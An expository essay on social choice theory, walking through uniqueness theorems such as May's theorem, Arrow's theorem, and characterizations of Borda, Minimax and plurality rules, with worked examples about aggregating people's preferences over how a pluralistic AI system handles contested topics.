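# Uniqueness theorems for combining people's preferences, and what they mean for pluralistic AI

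## Preferences, utilities and what a uniqueness theorem proves

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision. It began with questions about voting and juries in eighteenth-century France, and economists gave it its modern form in the 1950s. Artificial intelligence researchers have since taken it up because a language model serves millions of people who disagree about how it should behave. For example, one user might want a frank answer to a question about abortion, while another would rather the system stayed out of it. Whatever the developer does, including nothing, some users would have preferred something else.

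In practice the developer mostly settles the matter during training. Annotators compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, the developer fits a reward model (a learned function that scores answers) to their picks, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score well. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that this procedure treats conflicting picks as noisy readings of one shared standard. That is reasonable when the annotators do share a standard and only make occasional mistakes. When they don't, fitting a single score to all their picks combines their preferences by some rule, even if nobody chose that rule. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) raises questions that come before this step, such as which people the developer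 asks and what criteria those people apply.

### Three kinds of pluralistic AI

A developer might hope to avoid the problem by not settling on one answer. Pluralistic AI is designed to serve people whose values conflict, and *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three meanings of the phrase. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses the same three meanings and illustrates each with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

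An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents the whole range of reasonable answers, which here might be to expand broadly, to expand with exemptions, or to keep the present access. (The Overton window is the range of views that the public finds acceptable at a given time.) Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of the population agrees with it. A *steerable* model adopts the perspective that someone specifies. If asked to put access for people with limited mobility first, it consistently answers with that priority. A *distributional* model matches a population's spread of views. If residents split 50, 30 and 20 per cent among the three positions, it gives the three answers with those frequencies.

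None of these removes the need to combine preferences. Somebody has to draw the Overton window, and a badly drawn one produces false balance. Sorensen and colleagues suggest, as one method, polling people and setting a minimum level of support, which is itself a way of combining preferences. Somebody has to decide which perspectives a steerable model may adopt, and if the labels are too broad the model reduces people to stereotypes. A distributional model will repeat a harmful opinion as often as people hold it. Somebody also has to choose which population it should match, and the choice matters because a model can match a whole population while misrepresenting the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, one whose members choose option A with probability 0.8 and one whose members choose it with probability 0.2. A model that gives each group the other's probability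 matches the whole population perfectly but gets both groups wrong.

People who disagree about car-free streets may also disagree about how an AI system should discuss the subject, and someone still has to decide how it will.

### Profiles, rules and axioms

A *preference profile* is the list of everyone's preferences over the same options. An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns a preference profile into one group choice or ranking.

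The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that an aggregation rule is defined only by which result goes with which profile, so two procedures that always lead to the same result count as one rule. A rule is therefore a table that lists a result for every possible profile, which makes it possible to count rules. If three people vote between two options and no one abstains, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 profiles. The result for each profile can be the first option, the second, or a tie, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible aggregation rules.

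Most of the 6,561 rules are silly (one picks the first option no matter how anyone votes). But sensible rules also give different results once there are more options. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters who rank three options, A, B and C. The Borda rule, which ranks options by how often voters prefer them to the others, puts C on top with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and counts again, puts A on top. Ranked pairs, which works from head-to-head majorities, puts B on top. The same votes produce three different winners, so a developer who promises to "go by what people prefer" has not yet specified what the system will do.

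One way to choose among rules is to list the properties a rule ought to have and ask which rules have them. The economist Kenneth Arrow did this in 1951, whereas earlier writers on voting had mostly studied the properties of particular rules. In this field, an *axiom* is a condition that somebody requires an aggregation rule to meet. For example, anonymity requires that the result stay the same if people's preferences are swapped among them, and the Pareto condition requires that the group prefer one option to another if everyone in it does.

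The word "axiom" can mislead a reader who remembers it from geometry. Arrow called his conditions "value judgments", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) says they are not supposed to be more or less indubitable truths. One can reject such an axiom without contradicting oneself, and nearly every axiom on the famous lists has been rejected by someone.

### Rankings and expected utilities

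Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal have to choose one policy for how an AI system handles a contested topic. Under policy X the system answers freely, under Y it answers within limits, and under Z it declines to answer. Ann and Ben like X best, then Y, then Z. Cal ranks them in the reverse order.

Those are rankings, which give only the order of the options. Any numbers in the right order can represent a ranking. In an example from the philosophy textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent those preferences, and so do 100, 0 and −8. But such numbers can't guide decisions that involve chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) compares an even gamble between outcomes numbered 2 and 4, which averages 3, with an even gamble between outcomes numbered 0 and 5, which averages 2.5. The first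 gamble looks better. Renumbering the 5 as 10 keeps all four outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, so the second now looks better.

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found a way to get firmer numbers by asking people about gambles. Suppose Ann can choose between policy Y for certain and a lottery that yields X with probability *p* and Z otherwise. If *p* is close to 1 she will take the lottery, and if it is close to 0 she will take Y. At some point in between, say *p* = 0.6, she is indifferent. If we assign 0 to Z and 1 to X, the lottery is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 on average. Ann finds Y exactly as good as the lottery, so Y gets 0.6 as well. Numbers that represent a person's preferences over lotteries in this way make up an *expected-utility function*.

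The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary, though. If Z gets 1 and X gets 5, the same lottery is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, so Y gets 3.4. Every new number is four times the old one plus one, and Ann makes exactly the same choices as before. In general, if *u* is an expected-utility function for Ann, so is *a·u* + *b* for any positive *a* and any *b*. Temperature scales work the same way. Ten and twenty degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so it is meaningless to call a day at 20°C twice as warm as one at 10°C. The relative sizes of the gaps are the same on every scale. For Ann, Y is always 60 per cent of the way up from Z to X, which a ranking doesn't show.

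(The method can fail. Suppose Ann so dislikes a system that declines to answer that she would take Y over any lottery with the slightest chance of Z, though she still prefers X to Y. Then no *p* makes her indifferent, and Y gets no number. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that the method works for exactly those people whose preferences over lotteries meet a short list of conditions, among them that the person can compare any two lotteries and never prefers in a circle. For those people the function is unique apart from its zero and its unit.)

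Let Ben's answers match Ann's, and let Cal be indifferent between Y and a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of Z and a 40 per cent chance of X. With each person's worst policy at 0 and best at 1, the utilities are these:

| Policy | Ann | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (answer freely) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Y (answer within limits) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Z (decline) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

X is two people's favourite policy and the third person's least favourite, while Y is neither for anyone. Changing every 0.6 to 0.1 would leave everyone's ranking the same, so an aggregation rule that uses only rankings would have to return the same result for both tables. A rule that uses utilities could treat them differently. Comparing utilities across columns would still require care, because each person's zero and unit are arbitrary, so preferences over lotteries don't determine whether Cal's step from 0 to 1 is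 as large as Ann's.

### The form of the theorem

A *uniqueness theorem*, also called a characterization, is a proof that exactly one aggregation rule, or one family of rules, satisfies a given list of axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as the paradigmatic kind of result in formal work on social choice today. The standard wording is "a rule satisfies these axioms if and only if it is this rule", which means that this rule satisfies the axioms and no other rule does.

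The first claim can often be proved by a simple check. Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, a set of slides on May's theorem about majority rule, calls that half of the proof "quite trivial". The second claim is harder to prove because it covers every possible rule, including those that nobody has thought of.

With three voters and two options, May's conditions reduce the 6,561 possible rules to one. Under anonymity, only the number of votes on each side can matter, so a rule has to give a result for just four counts (3–0, 2–1, 1–2 and 0–3), and 3⁴ = 81 rules remain. Neutrality requires that relabelling the options relabels the result and changes nothing else. The result at 3–0 therefore determines the result at 0–3, and the result at 2–1 determines the result at 1–2, which leaves 3² = 9 rules. The last condition, positive responsiveness, requires that if an option is winning or tied and a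 voter switches to it, it must win. A rule that declares a tie at 2–1 fails this condition, because by neutrality it also declares a tie at 1–2, and the tie remains when one voter switches and the count goes from 1–2 to 2–1. Similar reasoning eliminates all the other rules except majority rule.

A careful author also checks that every axiom is needed, by dropping each one in turn and looking for another rule that satisfies the rest. For example, Hansen shows that a majority vote in which one person's vote counts double satisfies every axiom except anonymity. May (1952) is titled *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*. "Necessary" means that majority rule meets the conditions, "sufficient" that only majority rule meets them, and "independent" that none of them follows from the rest.

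An impossibility theorem, of which Arrow's is the best known, differs in that no rule at all meets the list.

A uniqueness theorem proves a conditional claim. Anyone who accepts all of its axioms is committed to the rule, however odd the rule's results look in a particular case, and anyone who rejects the rule must reject at least one axiom. The theorem therefore moves the argument from the rule to the axioms. This can be progress, because people often find it easier to judge an axiom such as anonymity than a table of results with thousands of rows, but the axioms still need a separate justification. Two uniqueness theorems can single out different rules without contradicting each other, because they start from different axioms or from different information about the people involved. The disagreement is then about which starting point suits the case.

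Three such theorems date from 1950 to 1955. May's theorem is that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only aggregation rule that gives a result for every preference profile and satisfies anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) introduced the economist John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem. It is that if the group and each person in it each have an expected-utility function, and the group's preferences respect the Pareto condition, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the people's utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights. The mathematician John Nash's bargaining theorem, of 1950, is that the only bargaining rule that satisfies his axioms is to choose the outcome with the largest *Nash product*, the product of everyone's utility gains over what they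 would get without an agreement.

May's theorem needs only which of two policies Ann, Ben and Cal each prefer. Harsanyi's theorem needs the utilities in the table. Nash's theorem needs those utilities and a *disagreement point*, which is what the three would be left with if they failed to agree. The table has no row for the disagreement point.

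## May's theorem and majority rule for two options

May wrote votes between two options, X and Y, as numbers. A person votes +1 if they prefer X, −1 if they prefer Y, and 0 if they are indifferent. The group's result takes the same three values, with 0 for a tie. An aggregation rule is any function that turns a list of votes into one of these values. Majority rule returns +1 when the list has more +1s than −1s, −1 when it has fewer, and 0 when the counts are equal.

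If people can also vote 0, three voters have 27 possible profiles. This raises the number of possible rules from 6,561 to 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, but only one still satisfies May's conditions.

Anonymity is unchanged. Neutrality now means that if every vote changes sign, the result changes sign too. Positive responsiveness also covers smaller moves. If X is winning or tied, and one person's vote changes from −1 to 0 or from 0 to +1, then X wins outright. The same holds for Y with the signs reversed. The fourth condition is that the rule is *decisive*, meaning it gives exactly one result for every possible profile (a tie counts as a result).

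Many later authors leave decisiveness out. Li (2022), in *Formalizing May's Theorem*, the first computer-checked proof of the theorem, points out that a function, by definition, gives one result for every input. The condition still adds something for a group with unusual opinions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it universal domain and describes it as requiring the rule to cope with any level of pluralism in the votes.

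### The proof

By anonymity, the order of the votes can't matter, so the result depends only on how many people vote +1, 0 and −1.

Suppose that out of five people, two vote for X, two vote for Y and one abstains, and that a rule meeting the conditions makes X the winner. If the X voters and Y voters all switch sides, Y must win by neutrality. But there are still two votes for each option and one abstention, so by anonymity the result must be the same as before, and X must win. This is a contradiction, so X cannot win the original vote. The same argument rules out a win for Y, so equal votes must give a tie.

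Now suppose that four of the five vote for X and one votes for Y, so that the profile is (+1, +1, +1, +1, −1). We can reach this profile from (+1, 0, 0, 0, −1), which is a tie by the argument above. If the second person's vote changes from 0 to +1, X wins by positive responsiveness. Changing the third and fourth votes to +1, one at a time, only adds support for X, so X still wins. A vote of three to two takes a single change, from (+1, +1, 0, −1, −1). Any lead for X, in a group of any size, can be reached from a tie in this way. If Y is ahead, we can reverse all the signs, apply the argument to X, and reverse them back.

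This version of the proof, which Hansen sets out as an induction on the size of the lead, relies on abstentions. If five people all have to take sides, no profile has equal votes, so the induction has no starting point. *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (2023) gives a proof that doesn't need abstentions. Suppose that three people vote for X and two for Y, and that Y wins or ties. If one X voter switches to Y, then Y wins outright by positive responsiveness. But X now has two votes and Y has three, which is the original profile with the labels exchanged, so by anonymity and neutrality X must win or tie, a contradiction. A rule that lets the smaller side win or tie has to do so whichever side is smaller, and then an option could lose ground by gaining votes.

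*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) shows that a weaker condition, *monotonicity*, can replace positive responsiveness in May's theorem if the number of voters is odd, everyone takes sides and the rule never declares a tie. Monotonicity requires only that gaining votes never hurts an option. Positive responsiveness is stronger in order to rule out ties.

### Rules that break one axiom

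A rule that favors the status quo violates only neutrality, just as giving one person two votes violates only anonymity. The mildest such rule is majority rule with ties going to the status quo. Hansen gives an example with a stronger bias, in which X needs more than twice as many votes as Y to win, so Y wins even when X leads three to two.

A rule that requires a two-thirds majority for either option to win, and otherwise declares a tie, breaks only positive responsiveness. With five voters, an option needs four votes to win. If X has two votes and Y has three, the result is a tie, and it remains a tie if one person switches from Y to X. Hansen's example of a rule that breaks decisiveness is a majority rule that adopts both options when the votes are equal, and so gives two results for one profile.

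Versions of these rules are widely used. Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, mention the two-thirds vote that the US Congress needs to override a president's veto, and the English criminal jury, which can convict by ten to two. They distinguish asymmetrical special majorities, where one option is the default and wins unless the other reaches the required majority, from symmetrical ones, where either option needs the special majority to win. The asymmetrical design violates neutrality, and the symmetrical design violates positive responsiveness.

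Goodin and List prove that no rule can treat the options alike (neutrality), tie only when the votes are equal, and still let a minority block a decision it finds unacceptable. Suppose any two people out of five can block X. By neutrality, any two can also block Y. If the vote is three to two, each side blocks the other's option, so the result is a tie even though the votes are unequal.

### Positive responsiveness and its substitutes

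Most of the criticism within the field has focused on positive responsiveness. Krukowski (2023), in *Majority rule as a unique voting method in elections with multiple candidates*, describes anonymity and neutrality as widely accepted, but quotes Campbell and Kelly (2000) as saying "it is not at all clear why" anyone should impose positive responsiveness.

If a thousand people split 500 to 500 and one of them changes sides, positive responsiveness requires the result to go from a tie to an outright win, even though opinion in the group has hardly moved. Anyone who wants broad support before the group acts will object to this. Rousseau would have objected too, since according to the encyclopedia article *Majority Rule*, he wanted more than a bare majority for important political decisions unless they were urgent. Goodin and List suggest that anyone with a reason to require a special majority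 also has a reason to weaken the condition, so that breaking a tie takes some larger number of switched votes.

Goodin and List prove that if we keep anonymity, neutrality and monotonicity but drop the requirement that one vote break a tie, the remaining rules are exactly the symmetrical special majorities. For five people who all take sides, there are four such rules: an option wins with at least three votes, with at least four, with all five, or never. The debate over positive responsiveness is about which of these four to use.

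The higher thresholds have a cost, which is that a tie isn't a policy. If X and Y tie, the AI system still has to respond in some way when a user raises the topic, and whatever it does becomes the default. The bias that neutrality excluded has then come back without anyone having defended it. Goodin and List accept that symmetrical special majorities need some further mechanism to settle what they leave open. (Sometimes there is a natural one. In their example of a drug with mild effects, the state approves it if there is strong evidence that it works, bans it if there is strong evidence that it does more harm than good, and otherwise lets shops sell it without official approval.)

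*Another characterization of the majority rule* (Asan and Sanver, 2002) characterizes majority rule without positive responsiveness. It keeps anonymity and neutrality, and adds the Pareto condition and a condition called weak path independence.

Gerhard Woeginger proposed a condition called "reducibility to subsocieties" in 2003. It applies the voting rule to every group formed by leaving out one voter, then treats the results as new votes. The rule must give the same answer for these as for the original votes. In the earlier three-to-two vote for X over Y, leaving out any of the three X voters gives a tie, and leaving out either Y voter gives X a three-to-one win. The new votes are therefore 0, 0, 0, +1 and +1. None of these is against X, so X wins under a suitable version of the Pareto condition. Krukowski's proof uses this step to work up from one voter, adding one at a time.

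A rule that requires unanimity among those who vote fails Woeginger's condition. With two votes for X and one for Y, it declares a tie. But the three pairs of voters produce a tie, a tie and a win for X, and if those results are treated as votes, with ties as abstentions, X wins. Woeginger motivated the condition with university councils whose chair abstains. He imagined that the chair rotates and that the council's decision should express the average opinion under all the possible chairs. It's not clear that someone who doubts positive responsiveness should find this condition easier to accept.

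Poplawski (2018), in *Self-consistency of voting implies majority vote*, starts from a condition that is much harder to reject, which is that a group's decision stands if a newcomer joins and votes for it. Together with anonymity, neutrality and a condition that abstainers make no difference, this guarantees that a winning option has more votes than the other. The option with more votes can still fail to win, because rules with a quorum or a higher threshold also satisfy these conditions. To get simple majority rule, Poplawski has to add that one extra voter can always break a tie, which is again the contested part of May's condition.

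Majority rule satisfies anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness, so every list of axioms that singles out majority rule implies all three, whether or not it mentions them. For example, Krukowski's survey includes a 2019 list by Alcantud that uses none of May's axioms but still implies all of them. A new list can give someone a better reason to accept majority rule, but anyone with a good objection to one of May's axioms will also have to reject at least one axiom on the new list.

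### Strength of feeling

Ann and Ben prefer policy X (answer freely) and Cal prefers Y (answer within limits), so the profile is (+1, +1, −1) and X wins two to one.

Perhaps Cal merely finds the free answers tasteless. Or perhaps the topic is a violent crime of which Cal was the victim, and free answers would lead strangers to Cal's door. The profile is (+1, +1, −1) in both cases, so X wins in both. The information disappears when people vote, before any axiom applies, because −1 is the strongest objection that anyone can register. Positive responsiveness then gives full force to the weakest preferences. In a tie, a person who moves from indifference to the faintest liking for X decides the matter, whatever the people who voted for Y stand to lose. (A developer who trains a model on whichever of two answers most annotators picked discards the same information.)

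Majority rule has a decent defence when the votes are all that anyone knows. We then have no reason to think that the smaller side feels more strongly than the larger one, so the majority's option is the better guess at which would do more good in total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a precise version, the Rae–Taylor theorem. Suppose each person gets a utility of 1 if the result matches their vote and 0 if it doesn't, and is equally likely beforehand to prefer either option. Then majority rule maximises everyone's expected utility. But using the same 1 and 0 for everyone assumes that they all have equally much at stake, and what happened to Cal shows that they don't.

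### Rights and irreversible choices

Neutrality requires that both options need the same number of votes to win. The standard case against it is a criminal jury. Convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one, so most people want conviction to need more votes than acquittal.

Irreversible decisions raise a similar doubt. If a town votes 51 to 49 to keep an old building, it can change its mind next year, but it can't undo a demolition approved by the same margin. Someone who expects opinions to change therefore has a reason to require more than a bare majority for demolition, even if they have no view about the building.

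Goodin and List reply that a bias can be fine, but whoever wants one has to justify both its direction and its size. Sometimes no option is the obvious default. They give the example of the European Union, where every member state may have a different status quo.

If one of the options violates someone's rights, the usual reply is that it should never have been put to a majority vote. Levitsky and Ziblatt (2025), in *When Should the Majority Rule?*, apply this reply to democracies. They place two things beyond the reach of majorities: individual liberties, such as freedom of speech and equality before the law, and the democratic process itself. Juan Perón's party shows why they include the process. It won a large majority in Argentina in 1946, then used it to impeach three of the five Supreme Court justices and to make it illegal to "disrespect" the government. Within these limits, Levitsky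 and Ziblatt argue that whoever wins the most votes should govern, and that a legislative majority should be able to pass ordinary laws without devices such as the US Senate's filibuster, which lets a minority of senators block them.

On this view, May's theorem applies to the options that remain after rights have ruled some out, and neutrality is much easier to accept there. The reply works well when people agree about what the rights are. Levitsky and Ziblatt concede that the scope of individual rights will always be in some dispute, and Cal's case may well be disputed. Cal thinks the limits in policy Y are a matter of right, while Ann thinks they are a matter of taste. Somebody then has to decide which it is. Levitsky and Ziblatt would protect basic rights with courts and high barriers to constitutional change, such as a two-thirds majority in both chambers. Those barriers favour the existing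 constitution, so they violate neutrality. Settling rights before the vote therefore limits majority rule to ordinary questions and uses a different rule to decide which questions are ordinary.

### Unequal stakes

Cal could also object to anonymity. Why should Ann's vote count for as much as Cal's when Ann has so much less to lose?

Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, argue that power over a decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it, where a stake is the difference the decision makes to a person's interests. Strong feelings about a decision don't by themselves give someone a stake in it. People usually defend equal votes by appealing to equal respect. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that when stakes are very unequal, equal votes are disrespectful to the people who have to submit to others whom the decision barely affects. They think equal votes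 are acceptable in general elections, where everyone's stakes are comparable.

Their proposal also serves part of the purpose of rights. Only Cal has a stake in what Cal thinks, so Cal, rather than the majority, should have all the power over it.

For a choice between two options, the proposal amounts to a majority vote weighted by each person's stake. Suppose the utilities in the table for Ann, Ben and Cal measure interests on a common scale. Moving from Y to X takes Ann and Ben from 0.6 to 1, so each has a stake of 0.4. It takes Cal from 0.6 to 0, so his stake is 0.6. X gets 0.8 and Y gets 0.6, so X still wins. If Cal's loss is actually ten times as large as the table shows, Y gets 6 and wins.

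The weighted vote always picks the option with the larger total, because each vote counts for the size of that person's gain or loss, and the gains from choosing an option exceed the losses exactly when its total is larger. With more than two options, weighted votes also can't produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as ordinary majority votes can. Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a more general version, in which gains to people who are badly off can count for more.

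Equal votes have a large practical advantage over weighted votes because nobody has to measure anything. A weighted vote requires a number for each person, comparable across people, and new numbers for every pair of options. People who would gain from a larger weight have a reason to exaggerate their stakes. Whoever sets the weights can also decide the outcome. Suppose Ann and Ben prefer X, with stakes of 0.4 each, and Cal prefers Y. X wins if an official sets Cal's stake at 0.7, and Y wins if the official sets it at 0.9.

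The history of unequal votes isn't encouraging either. Prussia's tiered voting system, which Levitsky and Ziblatt mention, in effect gave more votes to the wealthy. John Stuart Mill wanted to give extra votes to the educated because he thought they would judge better. Brighouse and Fleurbaey call Mill's scheme unacceptable but deny that one bad scheme discredits them all. That seems right, since neither Prussia's system nor Mill's gave extra votes to people with more at stake. But the worry about who sets the weights also applies to Brighouse and Fleurbaey's proposal to weight votes by stakes, and it is most serious when the stakes are hard to observe and the people setting the weights have an interest in the result.

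When stakes differ only slightly, equal votes are probably the safer choice, because errors in measuring the weights could easily be larger than the differences. But if free answers would bring strangers to Cal's door, Cal clearly has more at stake than Ann and Ben, even without precise measurement, and a two-to-one vote is a poor reason to choose X.

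## Rival extensions of majority rule to three or more options

Suppose Ann ranks the three policies X, Y, Z; Ben ranks them Y, Z, X; and Cal ranks them Z, X, Y. (Cal would like the system to decline, but prefers a frank answer to a partial one.) Ann and Cal prefer X to Y, Ann and Ben prefer Y to Z, and Ben and Cal prefer Z to X. Whichever policy they adopt, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative. This is a *majority cycle*, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785.

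May's theorem still applies to each pair of policies, but the three results don't form a ranking. If the group votes on one pair first and the winner then faces the remaining policy, whoever sets the order of the votes determines which policy wins. Z wins if the group starts with X against Y, X wins if it starts with Y against Z, and Y wins if it starts with X against Z.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow asked whether any other aggregation rule could turn people's rankings into a group ranking without this trouble. He required four things:

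- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule gives a group ranking for every preference profile.
- *The Pareto condition*: the group respects unanimous preferences.
- *Arrow independence*: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no one person whose preferences always become the group's.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no aggregation rule meets all four of these conditions: unrestricted domain, the Pareto principle, independence of irrelevant alternatives, and non-dictatorship. Majority rule meets the last three, but it violates unrestricted domain because it fails to produce a ranking when majority preferences form a cycle.

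Maskin (2025), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, observes that virtually every rule in use satisfies the other conditions but very few satisfy Arrow independence. The best reason to want Arrow independence is that it prevents spoilers. In Maskin's example, loosely based on the 2016 Republican primaries, 40 per cent of voters rank the candidates Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 35 per cent rank them Kasich, Trump, Rubio; and 25 per cent rank them Rubio, Kasich, Trump. 60 per cent of voters prefer Kasich to Trump, but Trump has the most first places because Rubio takes first places that would otherwise go to Kasich. Under Arrow independence, Rubio's position can't affect how the group ranks the other two.

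Most people who want a rule for three options therefore give up Arrow independence and look for a replacement. Uniqueness theorems then become possible again, and there are several.

### One hundred voters and three winners

Suppose 100 people rank options A, B and C as follows:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A | B | C |
| 5 | B | C | A |
| 21 | C | A | B |
| 21 | B | A | C |
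| 23 | C | B | A |

In head-to-head votes, A beats B by 51 to 49 and C by 51 to 49, while B beats C by 56 to 44. This makes A the *Condorcet winner*, the option that beats every other head-to-head. The Borda rule, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, elects B with 105 points, against 102 for A and 93 for C. *Plurality rule*, which counts only first places, elects C with 44, against 30 for A and 26 for B.

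For each of these winners, someone has proved that a rule choosing it is the only rule that satisfies some reasonable-looking list of axioms.

### Minimax

The *Minimax* rule picks the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. A Condorcet winner has no defeats, so Minimax picks A in the 100-voter example. In a cycle, every option loses to at least one other, and Minimax picks the one that would need the fewest extra voters to become the Condorcet winner.

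*An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives*, by Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit, adds two main axioms to May's. *Positive involvement* requires that a winning option still win if a new voter arrives who ranks it first. *Near immunity to spoilers* applies when option A would be the only winner without option B, and A beats B head-to-head. If B enters and does not win, A must still win. Two technical axioms require that a winner still win if every voter is duplicated, or if six new voters arrive, one with each possible ranking. Holliday and Pacuit prove that, with two or three options, any rule that satisfies all these axioms, including May's, must choose only Minimax winners.

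Together with the other axioms, the spoiler axiom implies that any Condorcet winner among three options must win. Plurality rule violates this axiom in the example with 100 voters. It elects C, but without B, A would beat C by 51 to 49. A also beats B, and B loses, so B has spoiled the election for A.

Positive involvement then determines the winner in a cycle. Suppose that two of nine voters rank A, B, C, four rank B, C, A, and three rank C, A, B. A beats B by one vote, B beats C by three, and C beats A by five. If C won, it would still have to win after adding two voters who rank C, B, A, because they rank it first. But B would then beat both A and C by one vote, so as the Condorcet winner it would have to win alone. Similarly, if A won, it would still have to win after adding four voters who rank A, C, B to the original nine. But C would then beat both A and B by one vote and have to win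 alone. B, which has the smallest defeat, must therefore win.

(If the margins run round the cycle in the opposite order, adding voters excludes only the option with the largest defeat. Holliday and Pacuit exclude the other one with positive responsiveness and the technical axioms.)

The theorem doesn't specify how to break ties between Minimax winners, and nobody knows whether it extends beyond three options. With four or more options, Minimax can elect one that loses to every other option head-to-head, if those losses are narrow. Someone who likes Minimax because it respects majorities will find that hard to accept.

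### The Borda rule

The Borda rule satisfies every axiom on Holliday and Pacuit's list except near immunity to spoilers. A beats C and would beat B by 51 to 49 if C withdrew, yet B wins under Borda when C takes part.

The difference comes from five voters. Each of the 51 people who prefer A to B gives A one more point than B. Of the 49 who prefer B, 44 give B one more point than A, and the five who rank B, C, A give B two more because they put C in between. B therefore gains 54 points on A, loses 51, and wins by three.

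Maskin thinks that these five voters should count for more. A ranking contains one clue about how strongly a person prefers one option to another, which is the number of options they place between the two. Arrow independence stops the group from using that clue. If an observer knows nothing in advance that distinguishes the options, the expected gap in utility between a person's first and third choices is larger than the gap between their first and second, because it also includes the gap between their second and third. Maskin's *modified independence* therefore lets the group's ranking of two options depend only on how each person ranks them and how many options each person puts between them.

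Maskin proves that the Borda rule is the only rule that satisfies modified independence, unrestricted domain, anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness, a continuity condition and *ranking consistency*. Ranking consistency requires that if several separate groups each arrive at the same ranking with no ties, the option at the top of that ranking also comes top when the groups are combined.

The main idea appears when everyone holds one of three rankings, ABC (A first, then B, then C), BCA or CAB. Suppose a third of the people hold each. If the group ranked A above B, then by anonymity and neutrality it would also rank B above C and C above A, which is a cycle. Ranking B above A leads to a cycle in the same way, so A and B tie. People who rank ABC and people who rank CAB both put A immediately above B, so by modified independence, replacing one of these rankings with the other doesn't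 change how the group ranks A and B. A and B therefore tie whenever exactly a third of the people rank BCA, whatever the mix of the other two rankings. By positive responsiveness, B is ahead if more than a third rank BCA, and A is ahead if fewer do. Two people who put A one place above B therefore balance one person who puts B two places above A, just as they do under the Borda rule. For other profiles, Maskin splits any tie in Borda points into balanced pieces of this kind, then recombines them using ranking consistency and continuity.

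None of these axioms refers to interpersonal comparisons. But a rule that lets one person's two-place gap cancel two people's one-place gaps involves such a comparison, and Maskin notes that the comparison emerges only when the axioms are imposed together.

The theorem fails without ranking consistency, though nearly every known rule satisfies that condition. Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules for three options that satisfy modified independence, anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness and the Pareto condition but still differ from Borda. One of these rules, which Maskin reproduces, adds a small correction to the difference in Borda points, enough to change the result when the totals are close. Maskin's proof also assumes a continuum of voters, so that ties are certain to occur somewhere. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule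 and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to finite groups by adding an axiom that the rule not be overly sensitive to small changes in people's preferences.

A more serious worry is that anyone who can add options can manufacture gaps. Suppose somebody proposes A*, a copy of A with one word changed for the worse, and all 100 people rank it immediately below A. A now has 202 points, B has 154, C has 142 and A* has 102, so A wins. Nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C. Maskin's inference about strength of preference assumed that the options were interchangeable in advance, and Maskin defends this for a rule that a group adopts before it knows what the options will be. That is fair enough, but it doesn't help against a person who writes the list of options once the rule is in place. (Under idealised conditions a reward model also ranks answers by their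 Borda scores, as Halpern and colleagues explain.)

*Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) weakens Arrow independence in a different way, replacing it with a condition called Coherent IIA. Together with five axioms that many known voting rules satisfy, this condition singles out Split Cycle, a rule that discards the narrowest majority in each cycle and elects whatever is then undefeated. For the 100 voters, Split Cycle picks A, whereas the previous way of weakening Arrow independence leads to B.

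### Plurality rule

C is ranked first by the most people but loses head-to-head to both A and B. Electing C seems hard to justify if we have the full rankings, but many elections collect only one vote from each person instead of a ranking.

In 2006, Goodin and List proved in *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule* that plurality rule is the only rule that satisfies May's conditions on such ballots, for any number of options. The proof of May's theorem without abstentions carries over. If a rule let A win or tie with 30 votes against C's 44, and 14 of C's voters then switched to A, the two counts would trade places, which leads to the same contradiction as with two options. The same argument excludes B if 18 of C's voters switch to B. Krukowski derives plurality rule for many candidates without positive responsiveness, by extending Woeginger's condition about leaving out one voter at a time.

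Goodin and List defend plurality rule only for ballots that name one option. They don't defend using such ballots, which they say hide majority cycles without resolving them. Arrow independence can't be stated for these ballots because voters don't rank the options below their favourite.

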